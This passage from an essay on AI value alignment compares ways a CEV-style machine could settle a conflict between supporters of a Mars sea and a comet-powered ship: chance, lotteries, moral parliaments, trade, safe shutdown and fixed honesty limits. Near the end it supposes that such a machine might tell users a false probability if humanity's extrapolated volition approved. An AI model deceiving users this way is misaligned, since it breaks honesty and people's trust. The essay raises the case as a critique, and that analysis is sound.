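With the second order of evaluation, the seed would determine whether everyone ends up wanting the sea or the ship. People in each run will approve of their own outcome, so it is more informative to ask them about the other one. If those who end up wanting the ship would still consider a sea on Mars a decent use of the comet, the choice of seed matters little. But if they value the sea at 0, as the ship's supporters do today, the sea isn't satisfactory to them.

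The seed is also hard to justify to the people who lose. The machine would have to tell today's supporters of the ship that, given a certain procedure and seed, they would have come to want the sea. They could reply that a different seed would have led the sea's supporters to want the ship.

### Tossing a coin

A coin toss at least makes the role of chance obvious, and doesn't require anyone to believe that the losers secretly agree. In Arbital's juice example, the coin toss comes last, and the loser gets a juice they are only "meh about". The example gives little support for tossing a coin when the loser would find the result terrible.

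The machine could flip a fair coin, which treats the two groups equally, or hold a lottery that gives the sea a 60 percent chance, which treats people equally. Under majority rule, 60 percent of people get the project they want. On average, the weighted lottery satisfies 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²) and the fair coin 50 percent, but both give the minority a chance of getting its project. If the same two groups had to decide about a hundred comets, majority rule would give the ship's supporters none, and the weighted lottery would give them about 40.

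However, a lottery between two options can leave out a third option that both groups prefer. Suppose the comet becomes a sea, and the ship's supporters get the Moon's shipyards for a century to build a smaller ship out of metal. The sea's supporters value this deal at 8, because they had other plans for the shipyards. The ship's supporters value it at 6. A fair coin flip is worth 5 to each group, so both would prefer the deal.

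### Bargaining in a parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), described a way to find such deals, designed for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

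The false belief stops a majority from ignoring everyone else. Bostrom imagines someone who gives 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to a theory that values everyone's happiness. The parliament might have this person live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the smaller party cares so much about that issue.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea with an example in which Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She gives 40 percent probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 percent to the view that the welfare of pigs also matters but that of clams doesn't, 10 percent to the view that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 percent to a view that forbids pork. The curry is permissible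 on views with a combined probability of 30 percent, less than either of the other meals. But Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them would strongly object to it.

Arbital applies the model to CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. In a parliament of 100 delegates, 60 would support the sea and 40 the ship.

| Outcome | Value to the sea's supporters | Value to the ship's supporters |
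|---|---|---|
| Sea | 10 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 10 |
| Lottery the delegates expect if talks fail | 6 | 4 |
| Sea, with the shipyards for the ship's supporters | 8 | 6 |

All 100 delegates vote for the deal, because both groups prefer it to the lottery. If the delegates knew that the majority would win anyway, the sea's supporters could take the comet and keep the shipyards. If no deal were available, each delegate would vote for their own project, and the sea would win by 60 votes to 40. The imaginary lottery therefore helps a minority only when a compromise exists.

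The parliament also has to discuss the comet and the shipyards together, because the delegates could not trade one for the other if each question were decided separately. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this problem and note that separate votes can also produce cycles like the one among the three neighbors. Putting every decision into a single vote would solve both problems, but working out what the delegates would agree on could become impossibly complicated.

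### Cederborg's objection

The lottery gives bargaining power to every minority, including people who want to hurt others. This is the flaw that Thomas Cederborg describes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). Yudkowsky's note on Arbital puts numbers on it. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, an empty universe 0 and hell −100, the lottery is worth

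0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the other 99 percent. They would rather give up everything they hoped for and accept an empty universe, so the fanatics can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell.

The lottery becomes worse than nothing once fanatics make up more than 1 in 101 people. If hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good, about 8,000 fanatics among eight billion people would be enough.

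Cederborg's own version is worse, because the 99 percent vote for a hell. His fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the heaviest punishment possible, but would accept a lighter one if it were certain. Suppose the heaviest punishment is worth −10,000 to the heretics. The lottery is then worth −99.01 to them, so they would vote for a guaranteed punishment worth −99. The lighter punishment can be as horrible as the fanatics like, provided the machine can devise a far worse one.

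No deal would be possible if the fanatics valued every outcome at exactly the opposite of its value to the heretics, because anything the heretics preferred to the lottery would be worse than the lottery for the fanatics. The threat works for fanatics who prefer a guaranteed lighter punishment to a 1 percent chance of the heaviest one, or who also want resources for themselves.

The heretics are also making concessions to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. The parliament never holds the lottery, so if they refused every deal, heaven would win by 99 votes to 1. They give in only because the rules make them believe the lottery will happen. But removing this belief from the model would, as Cederborg notes, let any solid majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

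To remove the threat, Cederborg proposes that the machine count a person's preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both tests, so they lose their leverage. Somebody still has to define concern for well-being, since a fanatic might sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. Cederborg thinks any common-sense definition would do, and he is probably right about torture.

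The rule doesn't help with the comet, because wanting a sea on Mars isn't a preference about any particular person. It can protect people from each other's cruelty, but they may still want to use the comet in incompatible ways.

### Dividing and trading

The two groups could also negotiate directly, without simulated delegates. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a near-best future is partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise. People can gain from a trade without sharing values, as long as they care about different things to different degrees. The deal over the shipyards works because the ship's supporters need the shipyards more than the other group does.

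How much people can gain also depends on whether they can have enough of what they want. Suppose there are 1,000 comets, and the groups divide them 600 to 400. If the sea's supporters want only one sea on Mars, and the ship's supporters want only one expedition, both groups get everything they want. But if each group wants as many seas or ships as possible, and each additional one matters as much as the last, the division is worth no more to them than a lottery for all 1,000 comets.

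A commenter on Arbital makes a similar point about growing wealth, which can remove most conflicts between people who want happy, normal lives. But many people also have wishes about the world as a whole, and satisfying any of those wishes takes resources that somebody else would use differently.

The terms of a trade also depend on what happens if the talks fail. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, each side's share seems to depend on its chance of winning if both kept fighting for everything. In one example, a legislature argues about an algorithm whose use makes robots suffer. The two sides eventually agree to allow it only when a company shows an ethics committee that it clearly needs the algorithm.

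Suppose the ship's supporters own most of the rockets and would win a fight over the comet with probability 0.8. They would expect 8 points from fighting, so they would reject the deal that gives them 6. If each side lost 3 points by fighting, they would expect only 5, and the sea's supporters would expect −1. The deal would then be better for both. Losses from fighting make compromise easier, but the terms still depend on who owns the rockets. The robots in the legislature's debate have no power, so they benefit only if somebody powerful cares about them.

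Giving everyone an equal share to trade with would be fairer in one sense. But the commenter on Arbital notes that it would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation an AI project needs. He suggests giving each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. This might prevent conflict, but it would give more influence to people because they are able to cause it.

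Cederborg's problem can also arise without a parliament. A group could bind itself to build something horrible unless others pay it not to. To prevent this, somebody would have to ban such threats and enforce the ban before trading starts, even against groups powerful enough to ignore it.

### Failing safely

A machine can also refuse to answer. Yudkowsky wanted a young Friendly AI never to guess when spread and muddle are too high. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that the failure is visible and harmless. He would also let the programmers stop the project at any point before the machine is irrevocably in motion, but not adjust its results.

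On Arbital, he puts shutdown at the end of a longer sequence:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone's volition.
2. It extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, which may only approve or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would use unchecked power without caring about anyone else.
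4. If the contributors' volition rejects this result too, the machine shuts down.

He designed these checks to catch horrors, such as a majority that wants to own artificial people as slaves. Both the sea and the ship would probably pass, so the checks wouldn't settle what to do with the comet.

If the machine suspends judgment only on the comet, the comet leaves and both groups get 0, whereas a coin toss would have been worth 5 to each. A fair coin is as impartial as refusing to choose, and it lets one group have its project. Refusal makes more sense when one of the possible answers would be a catastrophe and the machine can't tell which.

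Calling a programmer has a different drawback. If the programmer picks the sea, one person has decided for everyone, which CEV was supposed to prevent. The programmer could instead ask the public to vote on the comet. People's votes may not match their volitions, but in this example better information wouldn't change either group's mind.

Shutting down the whole machine is more serious. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, an early response to Yudkowsky's essay, Hibbard (2005) asked how a safe failure would stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, which published the essay.) He named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government as well-funded competitors. He also criticized the essay for telling people to ignore the politics of AI, since political action might be needed to restrain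 those competitors.

This objection is stronger the longer the programmers need to try again. Suppose the chance that somebody else builds a dangerous superintelligence is 5 percent each year. If redesigning the machine takes five years, the chance that this happens before they finish is about 23 percent. Yudkowsky could hardly dismiss the danger, since he writes in the essay that there are plenty of careless developers and that advances in computing keep making their task easier.

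His later plan, to attempt CEV only after a more limited Task AGI has removed the immediate danger, is a partial answer. If that worked, a safe failure of CEV would cause a delay but wouldn't leave the world exposed to competitors. However, the plan moves the hardest part of the problem to the limited AI, which has to work before a failure of CEV would be acceptable.

Hibbard thought CEV would probably fail. He argued that a prediction of the future gives a range of possibilities with different probabilities, and that there may be no single collective volition that applies to all of them. This closely matches Yudkowsky's idea of spread. Hibbard also argued that convergence is hard to imagine because the laws of physics are not settled. This argument is much weaker, because new discoveries in physics are unlikely to change basic wishes, such as people's wish that nobody poison their children.

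He preferred continuing interaction between a superintelligence and humanity over a "final" volition computed in advance. CEV is closer to this than he suggests, because the machine would wait for people's decisions and then extrapolate again.

### Standards that do not depend on convergence

The methods so far all start from what people want or would want. *Position* instead proposes standards that apply whether or not people's volitions agree. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so. The AI can't be even slightly dishonest to get a much better result, and it refuses if no action satisfies all three limits.

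Suppose the ship's supporters ask such an AI to help with their campaign. It could write them a persuasive speech, but it couldn't invent an endorsement from a famous astronaut. If it calculated that the ship had a 30 percent chance of arriving, it couldn't claim 90 percent, even if the lie would lead to a compromise everyone would later be glad of. A machine following CEV might tell that lie if humanity's extrapolated volition approved of it, and the paper gives this as a reason to prefer fixed limits.

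The limits can conflict, for example when a law requires the AI to be less than fully honest. If the law requires the AI to leave something out, the paper recommends interpreting the requirement as narrowly as possible and telling users about it where that is legal. If the law requires a false statement, the AI should decline to discuss the subject if it legally can. If the law does not allow silence, the AI's developers have to obey or leave the market.

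None of this settles whether the AI should choose the sea or the ship. *Position* leaves a question to people's differing values if both answers respect the limits and no external test shows that one side is right. One of its examples is economic growth against conservation, and the comet is a similar case. The AI could describe both projects fairly and calculate their costs, but people would still have to choose between them by a vote, a deal or a coin toss.

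Critics can also object that accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness are themselves the values of one culture. *Position* replies that each can be tested against something other than popular opinion. For instance, we can compare a factual claim with the world, and a business plan with the business it produces. The paper concedes that choosing such standards is also part of a tradition, but argues that they help with almost any goal. This is still a claim that volitions converge, though on means instead of ends. It has exceptions, since a dictator may get more from arbitrary power than from predictable rules.

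The standards may also allow more than the paper intends. It argues against following local majorities partly by citing UNICEF's estimate that roughly 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. But it notes that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and that the user's goal determines how to measure competence. An AI could therefore tell a father the truth about the harm, obey the local law, and still help him plan physical punishment. To rule this out, somebody has to decide that the child's welfare matters more than the father's wishes, and people's volitions might diverge on that too.
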